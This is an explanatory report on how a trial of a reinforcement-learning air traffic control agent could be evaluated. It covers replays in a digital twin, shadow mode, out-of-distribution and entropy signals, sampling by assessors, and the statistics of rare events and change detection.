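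Suppose controllers override 200 of the agent's 1,000 recommendations and accept the other 800, two of which turn out badly. The agent's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the overridden recommendations would have been harmless, to 20.2%, if all of them would have gone wrong. The outcomes in the log cannot narrow this range. The rate is probably higher than the 0.25% seen among accepted recommendations, because controllers tend to reject the advice that looks worst.

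Even when a controller accepts a recommendation, nobody sees what they would have done without it. The recommendation may also have been poor, with a later clearance correcting the problem it caused.

### Replaying a rejected recommendation

The digital twin can estimate the missing outcome, although Project Bluebird has not yet published a study of overrides that does this. A replay would have four steps:

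1. **Restore the situation.** The team loads the traffic as it was when the recommendation appeared, including the clearances in force, the coordinations and the wind. BluebirdDT simulates the trial sector and replays recorded tracks outside it.
2. **Apply the rejected recommendation.** The simulated aircraft responds after a realistic delay, since the controller would have needed time to read and speak the clearance, and the pilot to act on it.
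3. **Simulate it many times.** In each run, the twin draws different speeds and rates of climb or descent from the range it has learned for each aircraft type. The team also varies the wind and the pilot's delay.
4. **Compare it with the alternatives.** The team runs the controller's actual clearance, and no clearance at all, under the same sets of conditions.

If the team runs each option 300 times, loss of separation might occur in 90 runs with no clearance, 45 with the rejected recommendation, and three with the controller's clearance. The recommendation would have halved the risk compared with no clearance, but the controller was still right to override it because their own clearance reduced the risk much further.

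The team should simulate the controller's clearance even though its real outcome is known. The real flight is a single result under one set of conditions, and if it were compared with 300 simulated flights, the simulation's errors would affect only the agent's results. The real track is still useful as a check. If it lies outside nearly all the simulated tracks for the same clearance, the twin has modelled that aircraft badly and the team should discard the replay.

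The team must also decide what happens in the replay after the agent's recommendation. If no further clearances follow, the replay tests whether the recommendation alone ensured separation, but it may underrate a recommendation meant as the first step of a sequence. If the agent keeps control, the replay tests its whole sequence of decisions, without the corrections a supervising controller would make. Both results would be worth reporting.

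Replaying 200 overrides, with 900 runs of 20 minutes for each override, would take one machine 50 days, so the team might replay only a random sample. The sample should include some accepted recommendations, because the team can check the accuracy of those replays against what actually happened.

### How far to trust a replay

The twin's published accuracy is good enough to judge some overrides but not close calls. When Pepper and colleagues tested the twin on Boeing 737-800 descents, the mean absolute error in calibrated airspeed, roughly the speed on the pilot's instruments, was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for the industry's standard model. A 16.8-knot error lasting five minutes puts the simulated aircraft about 1.4 nautical miles ahead of or behind the real one, and farther at high altitude, where the same instrument reading means a faster aircraft. This hardly matters if a replay shows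 two aircraft passing 12 miles apart, but at 5.5 miles it could reverse the conclusion about the override.

Pepper and colleagues also compared the distributions of simulated and real descent times, measured to the bottom of the descent. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds, which means that if one ranks both sets of descents by duration and pairs them in order, the paired times differ by about 32 seconds on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, so the share of descents finished within any given time differs between the two sets by at most 15.8 percentage points.

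These figures describe a whole population of flights, but a replay concerns particular ones. The twin models aircraft by type and does not yet use live radar tracks to estimate how an individual aircraft is performing. If a heavily loaded 737 climbed unusually slowly, most simulated versions of that flight will climb too fast.

The twin reproduces the NATS college's training exercises much more closely, but this shows only that it can copy another simulator. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim it is accurate enough even for its intended use, training and testing agents.

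The errors also grow with time. In the tests Keane and colleagues describe, each simulated aircraft returns to its real position after six seconds or at the next clearance. A replay of a rejected recommendation can't be corrected this way, because the aircraft never followed that recommendation. After a few minutes, the aircraft are in different places under each simulated option, so they need different clearances, and the result depends increasingly on those later clearances. The team could report the risk after two, five and ten minutes and give the later figures less weight.

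The replay also leaves out neighbouring controllers. If the agent's heading would have taken an aircraft close to the sector boundary, the controller next door might have phoned or moved other traffic away. In the replay, neighbouring aircraft follow their recorded tracks, so the twin may show a loss of separation that the neighbouring controller would have prevented. BluebirdDT lets people control adjacent sectors, so the team could repeat a few important cases with a controller in the neighbouring position.

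Sometimes the twin cannot reproduce the controller's decision. According to Keane and colleagues, the twin does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances, and it treats an instruction to fly at 250 knots or more as exactly 250. If the controller rejected a turn and put the aircraft in a hold instead, the team can simulate only the turn.

The agent trained in the same twin. If simulated aircraft descend faster than real ones, the agent may learn to send traffic through gaps that real aircraft would miss. The replay would contain the same fast descents and make the advice look safe. Repeating the replay with a different aircraft model would help, but the standard industry model is only a partial check because Bluebird built the twin's model on top of it.

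### Shadow mode and hidden recommendations

In shadow mode, controllers do not see the agent's recommendations, so the agent cannot influence their decisions. If the agent and the controller choose the same turn, they have done so independently. An acceptance in a supervised trial does not show that the controller would have chosen the same turn without seeing the recommendation.

But shadow mode still has the missing-outcome problem, because the aircraft follows the controller's clearance whenever the controller and the agent disagree. More outcomes are missing than in a supervised trial, where a controller may accept a solution they would not have thought of and everyone can see how it turns out. The agent is also not necessarily wrong when the controller disagrees with it, since the Shannon controllers often disagreed with one another's workable solutions and sometimes with their own.

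A supervised trial could include short periods of shadow mode by hiding the recommendations for randomly chosen half-hours. The switch should happen when one controller takes over from another, to avoid distracting anyone in the middle of a conflict. If controllers' own clearances match 60% of the hidden recommendations, but they accept 90% of the displayed ones, the display appears to change about 30% of their decisions. Replaying a sample would help show whether the change is for the better. If the gap was only 10 percentage points in the first month, controllers have probably come to rely more on the agent.

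### Testing vigilance with wrong advice

A simulator is a reasonable place to test vigilance directly, by giving controllers a bad recommendation and seeing whether they reject it. Each supervising controller could spend an hour a month on simulated traffic in which one recommendation out of forty would send an aircraft through the level of crossing traffic. If 18 of 20 controllers caught the error in the first month and only 12 did in the fourth, the trial team should find out why.

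The errors have to be rare and varied, or controllers will start looking for them. Even then, controllers know they are in a simulator and may suspect a test, so they will probably catch more errors than they would at work.

Airport security screeners face similar tests at work. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, then notify the screener afterwards that it was added. Missing the picture lets nothing dangerous through because the bag doesn't contain that weapon.

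In live traffic, a controller who failed the test would send a real aircraft into danger. Controllers issue clearances by voice, so software could not withdraw the instruction. The safety officer might have only a few seconds to notice the mistake and interrupt, and the correction could confuse the pilot. Even if nothing went wrong, controllers who knew that some advice was deliberately false would have good reason to distrust all of it, so their overrides would partly reflect the testing rather than the agent's competence.

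On live traffic, the team therefore has to learn from the agent's own mistakes. The team can replay accepted and rejected recommendations to identify those that were probably dangerous, then calculate what share of them the controllers rejected. The team should investigate any that a controller accepted, even if a later clearance kept the aircraft far apart.

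## Warning signals from the agent and its input data

Assessors and replays can cover only a fraction of the agent's recommendations. Software can also monitor the agent's input data and the outputs of its two networks, with so little computing that it can run at every radar update. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* proposes three such signals for its hypothetical trial: how much the live inputs differ from the training inputs, how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, and how much reward the critic predicts. It leaves open how the trial would detect bad data. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues did not test any of these signals on the published policies, so the evidence comes from other agents in other simulations.

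### Checks on the incoming data

A data check takes the raw radar tracks and flight plans, along with the time of each measurement and the time it arrived. It produces a warning about a particular aircraft or feed.

- **Stale tracks:** Software subtracts the time of an aircraft's last measurement from the current time. With updates every six seconds, an age of 18 seconds means that at least two are missing. Some faults put a fresh time on an old position, so software should also check that aircraft are moving. A jet at 450 knots covers 0.75 nautical miles between updates and can't be in exactly the same place twice.
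- **Missing or outdated flight plans:** Software compares the aircraft on radar with the list of plans, and each plan with the clearances issued since. If the controller has sent an aircraft direct to a later waypoint, the original route is out of date.
- **Delays:** Software subtracts the time of measurement from the time of arrival. A constant delay of 12 seconds leaves no gap between updates, but it puts the same jet 1.5 miles behind its true position.
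- **Disagreement between sources:** Software compares the radar position with the one that the aircraft broadcasts from its own navigation system. It first has to project both to the same moment, because two accurate measurements taken four seconds apart will differ by half a mile.

These checks must run before other software prepares the agent's inputs, because that preparation can hide a fault. In the published system, the software caps the recorded distance between an aircraft and its route at 100 miles, so a corrupt value of 4,000 miles would reach the policy as 100. Missing values could be worse. If a flight plan disappeared and the software filled in a distance of zero, the policy would receive the same number as for an aircraft exactly on its route.

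Comparing two data sources doesn't reveal a fault they share, which can happen when one computer processes both. Even perfect data doesn't show how the policy will use it, and an agent with accurate traffic data can still turn an aircraft too late.

### Distance from the training inputs

An out-of-distribution detector takes the agent's current inputs and calculates how unlike the training inputs they are. One of the simplest uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give in its squared form:

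z = (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x is the list of current inputs and μ is the list of their training averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varied and which inputs varied together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when some inputs are nearly duplicates. The team could set the alarm at a value of z that only 1% of ordinary simulated traffic exceeds.

Two of the published policy's inputs are the turn an aircraft would need to face its next waypoint and the turn to face the one after. These are usually similar on a fairly straight route, so suppose their correlation in training was 0.9. If both are one standard deviation to the right of average, z is about 1 (leaving out λ). If one is a standard deviation to the right and the other a standard deviation to the left, z is 20, because the combination is unusual even though neither turn is unusual by itself.

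The formula can still miss new situations because it measures distance from a single centre. Suppose the other aircraft in training was always about 60 degrees to the left or right. The average is then straight ahead, so a head-on encounter would look typical on that input, even though the agent never trained on one. The formula also compares inputs only in pairs, so it can miss a new combination of three if each pair is familiar. Detectors that estimate how many training examples lie near the current inputs can avoid both problems, but the number of examples they need grows quickly with the number of inputs.

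A detector also can't respond to anything missing from its data. If it used only the published avoidance policy's ten inputs, it would give the same score whether or not a third aircraft was in the way. It should therefore use data on more of the surrounding traffic than the policy does.

Even a perfect detector would measure how familiar a situation is to the agent, not how well the agent handles it. The agent may have seen a certain kind of crossing many times in training and learned to resolve it late every time. It may also handle an unfamiliar situation well.

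Live aircraft don't fly exactly like those in the digital twin, so much of the live traffic may look slightly unusual to the detector. If it gives too many alarms, the team will be tempted to refit it to live traffic. That would reduce the alarms, but the detector would no longer measure how far the traffic is from what the agent trained on.

### Tests of detectors on other agents

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test environment. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs. For each of nine kinds of fault, they then did 20 more runs and introduced the fault a third of the way through each one.

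They scored the detectors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the best detector's result for six of the faults. The last column gives the share of normal moments that would raise a false alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

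| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs randomly drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Every movement becomes larger than normal | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| An engine command sticks | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Movements gradually become larger | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Inputs arrive up to ten steps late | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| Movements change only after one particular action | 0.636 | 87.6% |

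The detectors missed late data because each late observation is a normal one from a few steps earlier. A live radar feed could easily develop the same fault, but software can catch it by subtracting each observation's timestamp from the current time. Simple data checks like this are therefore worth having even if the trial also uses an elaborate detector.

The detector that did best on late data, and on most of the faults that changed how the spacecraft moved, uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then measures how far the closest prediction is from what happened. In air traffic, it would check whether an aircraft told to turn right is turning right at about the expected rate. The detector would need the clearance the controller issued. If it used the agent's recommendation instead, it would raise an alarm whenever the controller rejected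 a turn and the aircraft flew straight.

Small changes were much harder to detect than large ones. The prediction-based detector had an AUROC of 0.927 when the spacecraft's movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal. In the 15% case, catching 95% of the faulty moments would have meant false alarms on 69.5% of the normal ones.

The threshold matters as much as the score. The prediction-based detector raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest it had given to a set of normal runs. When data arrived late, the detector took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 left after the fault began, so it probably gave no alarm in most runs.

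Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 15 detectors in six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their new detector did best, with an average AUROC of 0.958 and false alarms on 12.8% of normal moments at a 95% detection rate. The prediction-based detector had an AUROC of 0.917 and a false alarm rate of 22.0%, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.827 and 38.5%.

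The new detector compares each step with two models, one that predicts the next state and one that infers the previous state. A version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. The same three researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning detector, so an independent test would be welcome.

These averages cover only the four kinds of fault whose severity the researchers could control properly in every environment. They exclude late data, which the researchers could test in only two environments. In those two, the new detector's AUROC was about 0.68, no better than the best result in the earlier study.

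### How far these results carry over

As in LunarLander, missing values will probably be easy to detect in a London sector, while late data and small changes in movement will be hard to detect. The exact detection rates will probably differ, because LunarLander has only one vehicle and eight inputs. Extending the published avoidance policy to twelve aircraft would give it 180 inputs, four for each aircraft and two for each of the 66 pairs. The covariance matrix would have 16,290 separate entries to estimate, compared with 55 for the policy's present ten inputs. These detectors also need a fixed number of inputs, but the number of aircraft in a sector changes from minute to minute.

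False alarms are a practical problem at any of these rates. In the larger comparison, most detectors used a threshold that about 5% of normal moments exceeded. With 600 radar updates an hour, that would be 30 false alarms an hour, although many would come in clusters. At this threshold, the new detector responded to a fault after 11 steps on average, and the Mahalanobis distance after 53. If detection took as many steps in air traffic, at six seconds a step, the delays would be about one minute and five minutes, and even one minute could be too long for two jets flying head-on.

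The benchmarks also measure whether a detector notices a fault, not whether the fault makes the agent perform worse. In the LunarLander study, the researchers added five of the nine faults to recordings after the agent had finished flying, so those faults could not have affected its performance.

In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) studied an agent closer to the Bluebird agent. They trained it to separate aircraft by changing their speeds in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, then tested it on three route layouts it had not seen. They added small random errors to the inputs, randomly switched off parts of the network, and let the resulting copies vote on each action. In the heaviest traffic on one layout, the average number of aircraft that got through without coming within 3 miles of another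 rose from 18.8 to 29.2. The gains on the other two layouts were about four aircraft each.

A split vote might be a useful warning, since it means a small error in the data could change the recommendation. But Guo and colleagues used the votes to choose better actions and did not report whether split votes came before conflicts, so their study gives no detection or false alarm rates. The random errors they added to each input, up to a tenth of its range, would also be too large for Bluebird's inputs. In the published policy, an error of that size could change the distance between two aircraft by up to 15 nautical miles.

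### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The published avoidance policy has five actions: turn either of two aircraft left or right, or do nothing. If each has a probability of 0.2, the entropy is log 5, or about 1.61 nats, which is the maximum. If one action has a probability of 0.96 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is

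−(0.96 × log 0.96) − 4 × (0.01 × log 0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22 nats.

A policy can be wrong even when its entropy is low, which is often read as confidence. If a frozen radar feed shows two aircraft 20 miles apart when they are 12 miles apart, the policy may assign a probability of 0.96 to doing nothing. Its entropy is then 0.22, the same as if doing nothing were right.

High entropy can be equally misleading. If turning an aircraft left would work as well as turning it right, a policy that gives each turn a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, even though both are good solutions. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) notes that very different manoeuvres can safely resolve the same conflict, but that many policy networks tend to favour a single one. Such a network may have low entropy simply because of its design.

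Entropy also depends on training. PPO can give the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and Carvell, De Ath and colleagues used one. A version trained with a larger bonus would probably have higher entropy in the same traffic without being less competent, so each version needs its own threshold. Because the wrapper merges small turns, a recommendation to turn 70 degrees comes from at least seven queries to the policy, each with its own entropy. The team would have to decide whether to record the average or the highest.

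In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested entropy on agents trained with PPO, the algorithm Bluebird uses. The agents played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Each agent trained on four levels, and the researchers checked whether its entropy was higher on new levels. Of 40 agents, eight learned the game well enough to be included.

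For the fully trained agents, entropy had a median AUROC of 0.63, with individual results from 0.52 to 0.76. The AUROC was higher, at 0.74, when entropy was calculated from a copy of the policy saved after its first training update, when it had hardly learned to play. Sedlmeier and colleagues describe their method as reliable based on that early copy. A trial would use the fully trained policy, for which entropy was a weak signal and did slightly worse than a standard detector that did not use the policy.

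### The critic's forecast

A sudden drop in the critic's estimate of future reward might be a sign that the traffic is becoming harder to manage. The estimate gives less weight to later rewards. In the published system, the weight falls by 1% with each step, so a penalty ten minutes away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Software can also check the critic's forecasts against what happens next. After each step, the prediction error is

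δ = r + 0.99 V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward for that step and V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate is −20, the step brings a reward of −0.5 and the next estimate is −19.7. The error is almost zero, so events are going as forecast. If the next estimate is −30 instead, the error is −10.2, which means that the outlook has become much worse in six seconds.

A low estimate may simply reflect a busy sector. If the reward included a separation penalty for every pair of aircraft, six aircraft would incur 15 penalties and twelve would incur 66. The estimate would fall as the sector filled up, even if the agent controlled all twelve perfectly. According to the case study, a low value does not mean the agent will fail, and somebody would have to establish how the estimate relates to safety margins.

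The critic also inherits any fault in the reward. If the reward allows a climb through another aircraft's level, its estimate will stay high during the climb. The prediction error won't reveal the problem either, because it compares the critic's forecast with the same faulty reward.

Two features of the trial would make the prediction error harder to interpret. The critic predicts the reward that would follow if the agent's policy controlled the traffic, but in the trial the supervising controller makes the decisions. If the controller takes an aircraft off its route to avoid a storm, the reward falls and the error becomes negative, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The published policies were also trained in thirty-minute episodes that ended with a bonus of up to 35 points. Live traffic has no such ending, so a critic trained this way could keep predicting a bonus that the agent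 never receives.

Developers could train several critics and measure how much their estimates disagree. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that disagreement within a group of networks reliably identified unfamiliar situations, while a method that needs less computation, randomly switching off parts of one network, did not. Those agents chose actions directly from their value estimates, so the result may not apply to PPO, where the critic doesn't choose the actions. Critics trained on the same reward would also share its faults and could all make the same bad forecast.

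### Calibrating the signals against assessors' grades

None of these signals contains information about the standard that NATS expects of a controller. To find out whether a signal is related to competence, the trial team has to compare it with judgements that apply that standard. Software would record every signal with each recommendation, and assessors would grade a random sample of the recommendations without seeing the signals.

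Suppose assessors grade 1,000 recommendations and find 40 that fail to ensure separation. The detector had flagged 100 recommendations, including 20 of the 40 faulty ones. A flagged recommendation is faulty 20% of the time and an unflagged one about 2% of the time. The detector is useful for finding faults, but it misses half of them, so the absence of a flag is not enough to justify trusting a recommendation.

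The team should then check whether the signal adds any information beyond a count of aircraft. If low value estimates go with poor grades overall, but not among sessions with similar numbers of aircraft, the estimates only reflect how busy the sector is.

Traffic metrics provide many more cases than assessors can grade. For example, the team could compare entropy with the risk that the digital twin calculates for each recommendation. This comparison is a less independent test of the critic's forecasts. The critic was trained in the same twin, so its forecasts may match the calculated risk only because both share the twin's errors.

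With enough graded cases, the team could combine the signals into an estimated probability that a recommendation is faulty. It should fit the calculation to cases from the early months and test it on later ones. If the estimates are accurate, about one in ten recommendations with an estimated probability of 10% should be faulty. The team would have to repeat this work after retraining the agent, because a new network may produce quite different entropies and value estimates in the same traffic.

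### Choosing what people review

Until the team has done this calibration, it can use the signals to choose which sessions assessors look at, such as those with the most unusual inputs, the highest entropy or the largest prediction errors. A false alarm then takes up some of an assessor's time but doesn't disturb the controller.

Some sessions must still be chosen at random, or nobody will find the faults that the signals miss. The results also need weighting. In the example above, suppose assessors had reviewed all 100 flagged recommendations but only 90 of the 900 unflagged ones, and found 20 faults in the first group and two in the second. Adding these up gives 22 faults in 190 recommendations, or 11.6%. But each unflagged recommendation in the sample stands for ten, so the two faults found there represent about 20. The estimated total is therefore about 40 faults in all 1,000 recommendations,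 or 4%.

The case study suggests showing the supervising controller the critic's estimate in real time. That should wait until the team knows what the estimate means, because a reassuring number could encourage the controller to accept bad advice. Seeing the estimate would also influence the controller's overrides, making them less useful as independent evidence about the agent.

The controller should get warnings about faulty input data from the first day of the trial, because data checks don't depend on the assessors' grades. For example, a position that is 30 seconds old is wrong however the assessors grade the agent's recommendation.

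## How much a trial of limited length can show

Reviews, metrics, override records and warning signals all depend on how much traffic the trial handles. A sector open 16 hours a day provides 5,840 hours a year. A first trial would probably last months, which is long enough to find a common fault or a large change in the agent's advice, but far too short to show that dangerous events are as rare as they should be. The calculations below use invented rates for illustration, except where a named source supplies the figures.

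### No losses of separation in 1,000 hours

Suppose the trial runs for 1,000 hours, about nine weeks, without a loss of separation. If losses occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If the agent has no losses of separation in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every three weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but a trial of that length can't establish that. A single loss in those hours would raise the bound to 4.7 per 1,000 hours, and the trial would need another 580 hours without a loss to bring it back to 3.

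The trial would need about 300,000 hours without a loss to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000 hours. That would take 51 years in one sector. Running the trial in 15 sectors at once, about as many as London normally has open, would still take more than three years and would mean treating 15 different sectors as if they had the same risk.

### Comparing the trial with human controllers

Regulators publish rates of separation loss under human control in different units. EASA has charted them per million flight hours, while BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation office, counts reports per 10,000 aircraft movements and recorded 7% more in 2023 than in 2019. A flight hour is one aircraft flying for one hour, so a sector with ten aircraft accumulates ten flight hours every hour.

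Suppose human controllers have 100 losses per million flight hours, a round number chosen for the arithmetic and not a measured rate for London. With an average of ten aircraft in the sector, that is 1 loss per 1,000 sector hours. If each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross, 50 cross every hour, so the same rate is 0.2 losses per 10,000 crossings. This still can't be compared directly with the Swiss figures, because one flight may cross several sectors.

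If human controllers lose separation once every 1,000 hours on average, they would complete a 1,000-hour trial without a loss 37% of the time. A controller working with the agent would do so 14% of the time if their loss rate were twice as high, and 61% of the time if it were half as high. A trial without a loss is therefore only weak evidence about whether the agent makes losses more or less likely.

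To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the human one, the pair would need a longer trial, of 3,000 hours without a loss. But a pair exactly as good as human controllers would have a 95% chance of at least one loss in those hours, and so of failing.

The agent could look worse than human controllers only because its losses were counted more strictly. Incident reports depend on somebody filing them, whereas software in the trial would catch every brief breach. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report* (2025) says its review commission has begun detecting risks directly from flight tracks to complement reports. The trial team could do the same with the digital twin's archive, which holds ten years of records for one sector. Those records cover about 58,000 hours and, at the illustrative rate, would contain about 58 losses. That would be enough to estimate the human rate to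 within roughly a quarter either way, although changes to the airspace would make the older years less relevant.

Accidents are too rare to be useful for this comparison. According to EUROCONTROL, between 2020 and 2023 the countries it covers reported no accidents among aircraft over 2,250 kilograms that air traffic management had contributed to.

### Counting more frequent events

NATS had the same shortage of data on its own controllers. Its *Future ATM safety measurement* (2013) describes how, as serious events became rarer, the company turned to a wider class of events and analysed how many barriers had remained before an accident. Those events also became rarer. NATS's *Using data to create predictive safety models* suggests, as one substitute, cases where an aircraft strays 300 or 400 feet from its cleared level while staying horizontally clear of other traffic.

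A newer measure is used to find pairs of aircraft in past flights that could have come into conflict if nobody had acted. NATS's *Time to Conflict (TTC)* (2024) describes its use where arrivals to Cardiff and Bristol meet. The analysis found four events, all of very low significance, and only one involved the combination of arrivals and runways that had worried managers. Two aircraft had been heading straight towards each other, and both turned before they lost separation. In another area, there had been one actual loss of separation since NATS redesigned the airspace.

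CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) argues that providers should adopt the measure alongside counts of broken rules. But NATS doesn't intend to use it as a safety metric, and reports that controllers tend to think they learn nothing new from it.

In the trial, the most useful frequent event to measure is probably a recommendation that fails to ensure separation. If assessors grade 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations and find 40 such failures, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 5%. This estimate is precise and takes only a modest amount of work, but nobody knows how to convert it into a rate of separation loss. The conversion depends on how often the controller misses a bad recommendation and how often the geometry of the traffic then leads to a loss. Halving the number of bad recommendations might not halve the losses, because those that remain could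 be the ones controllers find hardest to spot.

### What a sample of sessions can find

A review has a similar problem with uncommon flaws. If a flaw is visible in a share p of sessions, the probability of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the flaw appears in one session out of 50. The three runs of an MBT assessment would have about a 6% chance of revealing it, a monthly review of twelve sessions 22%, and 18 sessions 30%. A 95% chance of seeing the flaw would require 149 sessions, which is more than a year of monthly reviews.

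Even that number assumes the assessor always notices the flaw. If assessors notice it 70% of the time, the number rises to 213. One sighting may not be enough, because an MBT assessor tends to disregard an isolated slip. An assessor who noticed the flaw every time it appeared would need 236 sessions to have a 95% probability of seeing it at least twice.

The formula also treats the sessions as independent. Suppose the flaw appears only in a strong westerly wind that blows one day in 50, and then affects every session that day. Twelve sessions from twelve different days have a 22% chance of including such a day. Twelve sessions from only three days have a 6% chance, the same as three sessions from three days, because the other nine add no new days. This problem is easy to avoid by spreading the sample across days, seasons and controllers.

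Choosing sessions by risk can improve the odds of seeing the flaw much more. Suppose a warning signal flags a tenth of all sessions, including half of those with the flaw. The flaw then appears in 10% of flagged sessions, compared with 2% of all sessions.

| How assessors choose twelve sessions (illustration) | Chance of seeing the flaw |
|---|---|
| All at random | 22% |
| Eight flagged, four at random | 60% |
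| All flagged | 72% |

Reviewing 29 sessions, all of them flagged, would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. But 10% of flagged sessions have the flaw, five times the rate across all sessions, so this sample would overstate how common it is. Weighting can't correct the estimate because unflagged sessions had no chance of selection.

In the mixed sample, the four random sessions can catch flaws that the signal misses entirely, but the chance that they include a flaw this rare is only 8% each month.

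### Detecting a change with a cumulative-sum chart

The team also needs to know when a rate has changed. It can use a cumulative-sum chart, a method factories have used since the 1950s, which updates after every observation. Comparing monthly figures wastes information, because a change halfway through a month gets averaged with the normal weeks before it.

Suppose controllers normally override 8% of recommendations, and the team wants to detect a rise to 12%. The chart keeps a score S, which starts at zero. Each recommendation adds the logarithm of how much more probable the controller's response would be at 12% than at 8%:

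- An override adds ln(0.12/0.08), or 0.405.
- Any other response adds ln(0.88/0.92), or −0.044.
- If S falls below zero, it goes back to zero.
- If S reaches the threshold, here 5, the chart gives an alarm.

At the normal override rate, 100 recommendations lead to about 8 overrides and change the score S by 8 × 0.405 − 92 × 0.044, or about −0.8, so S stays near zero most of the time. At a 12% override rate, S gains about 0.95 per 100 recommendations. At that pace it would reach 5 and trigger the alarm after about 520 recommendations. The actual average is shorter, about 440, because S can't go below zero, which limits how much a run of accepted advice can lower it.

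The reset to zero keeps the chart sensitive. Without it, six months of good results would build up a large negative score that a real deterioration would first have to cancel.

Lowering the threshold brings faster alarms but more false ones. These approximate averages apply to the same change:

| Threshold (illustration) | Recommendations before a true alarm | Recommendations between false alarms |
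|---|---|---|
| 3 | 230 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 330 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 440 | 20,000 |

At 1,000 recommendations a month, a chart with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm about two weeks after the change and a false alarm about every 20 months. That seems tolerable for one chart. If the team ran 20 unrelated charts for different metrics at this threshold, it would get a false alarm about once a month.

The chart is best at detecting the change the team designed it for. If the override rate rises only to 9%, the score still tends to fall, and the chart may take thousands of recommendations to raise an alarm. The team also needs a second chart to detect decreases, because controllers who stop checking the agent's advice will override it less often.

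A wrong baseline is a more common problem. If the team estimates the normal rate from the first 500 recommendations, an estimate of 8% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the true rate were 10%, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 1,300 recommendations instead of every 20,000.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change. Recommendations aren't independent of each other. If the agent revises its advice six times for one conflict and the controller ignores every version, the log could show six rejections of essentially the same idea. Counting one response per conflict would better fit the chart's assumption of independence.

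### Why repeated checks mislead

Many teams would use a simpler method, testing each month whether the override rate in all the data so far differs from 8% and investigating if the result is significant at the 5% level. When nothing has changed, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but each repeated test adds another chance of one. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14% with five tests of accumulating data and 19% with ten. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

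The same problem arises in reverse if the team keeps extending a disappointing trial and stops at the first good result. The test in the final report then looks sound, but stopping this way has made it far too easy to pass.

Sequential methods use stricter significance thresholds to allow for repeated looks at the data. A team that plans five looks in advance can use a design Stuart Pocock published in 1977, which requires significance at about 1.6% each time and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Other designs are very strict early and relax later, so only a very large difference stops a trial in its first month.

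Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the team check the result after every recommendation. It adds up the same scores as the cumulative-sum chart but never resets the sum. If the team accepts a 5% risk of each mistake, it concludes that the rate is 12% when the sum reaches 2.94 and 8% when the sum reaches −2.94. Until then, the test continues. In this example, a decision takes around 300 recommendations on average, whereas a test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 600.

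Wald's test suits a question with one answer, such as whether a new version has a higher override rate than the old one, because it assumes that the rate stays the same throughout the test. In a trial already under way, the rate may change on any day, so a cumulative-sum chart is more suitable.

### The case against relying on testing

Better statistics can't produce evidence that the trial never collected. Software engineers reached this conclusion decades ago about aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years on average.

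Fixing faults as they are found may take far too long to reach the target, even if the program keeps improving at the same rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but each remaining bug would be rarer than the one before, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond any data.

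Faster testing helps only up to a point. At 50 times real time, one machine running BluebirdDT could simulate 300,000 hours in 250 days, but a result with no failures would apply to London only to the extent that the twin is realistic. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test.

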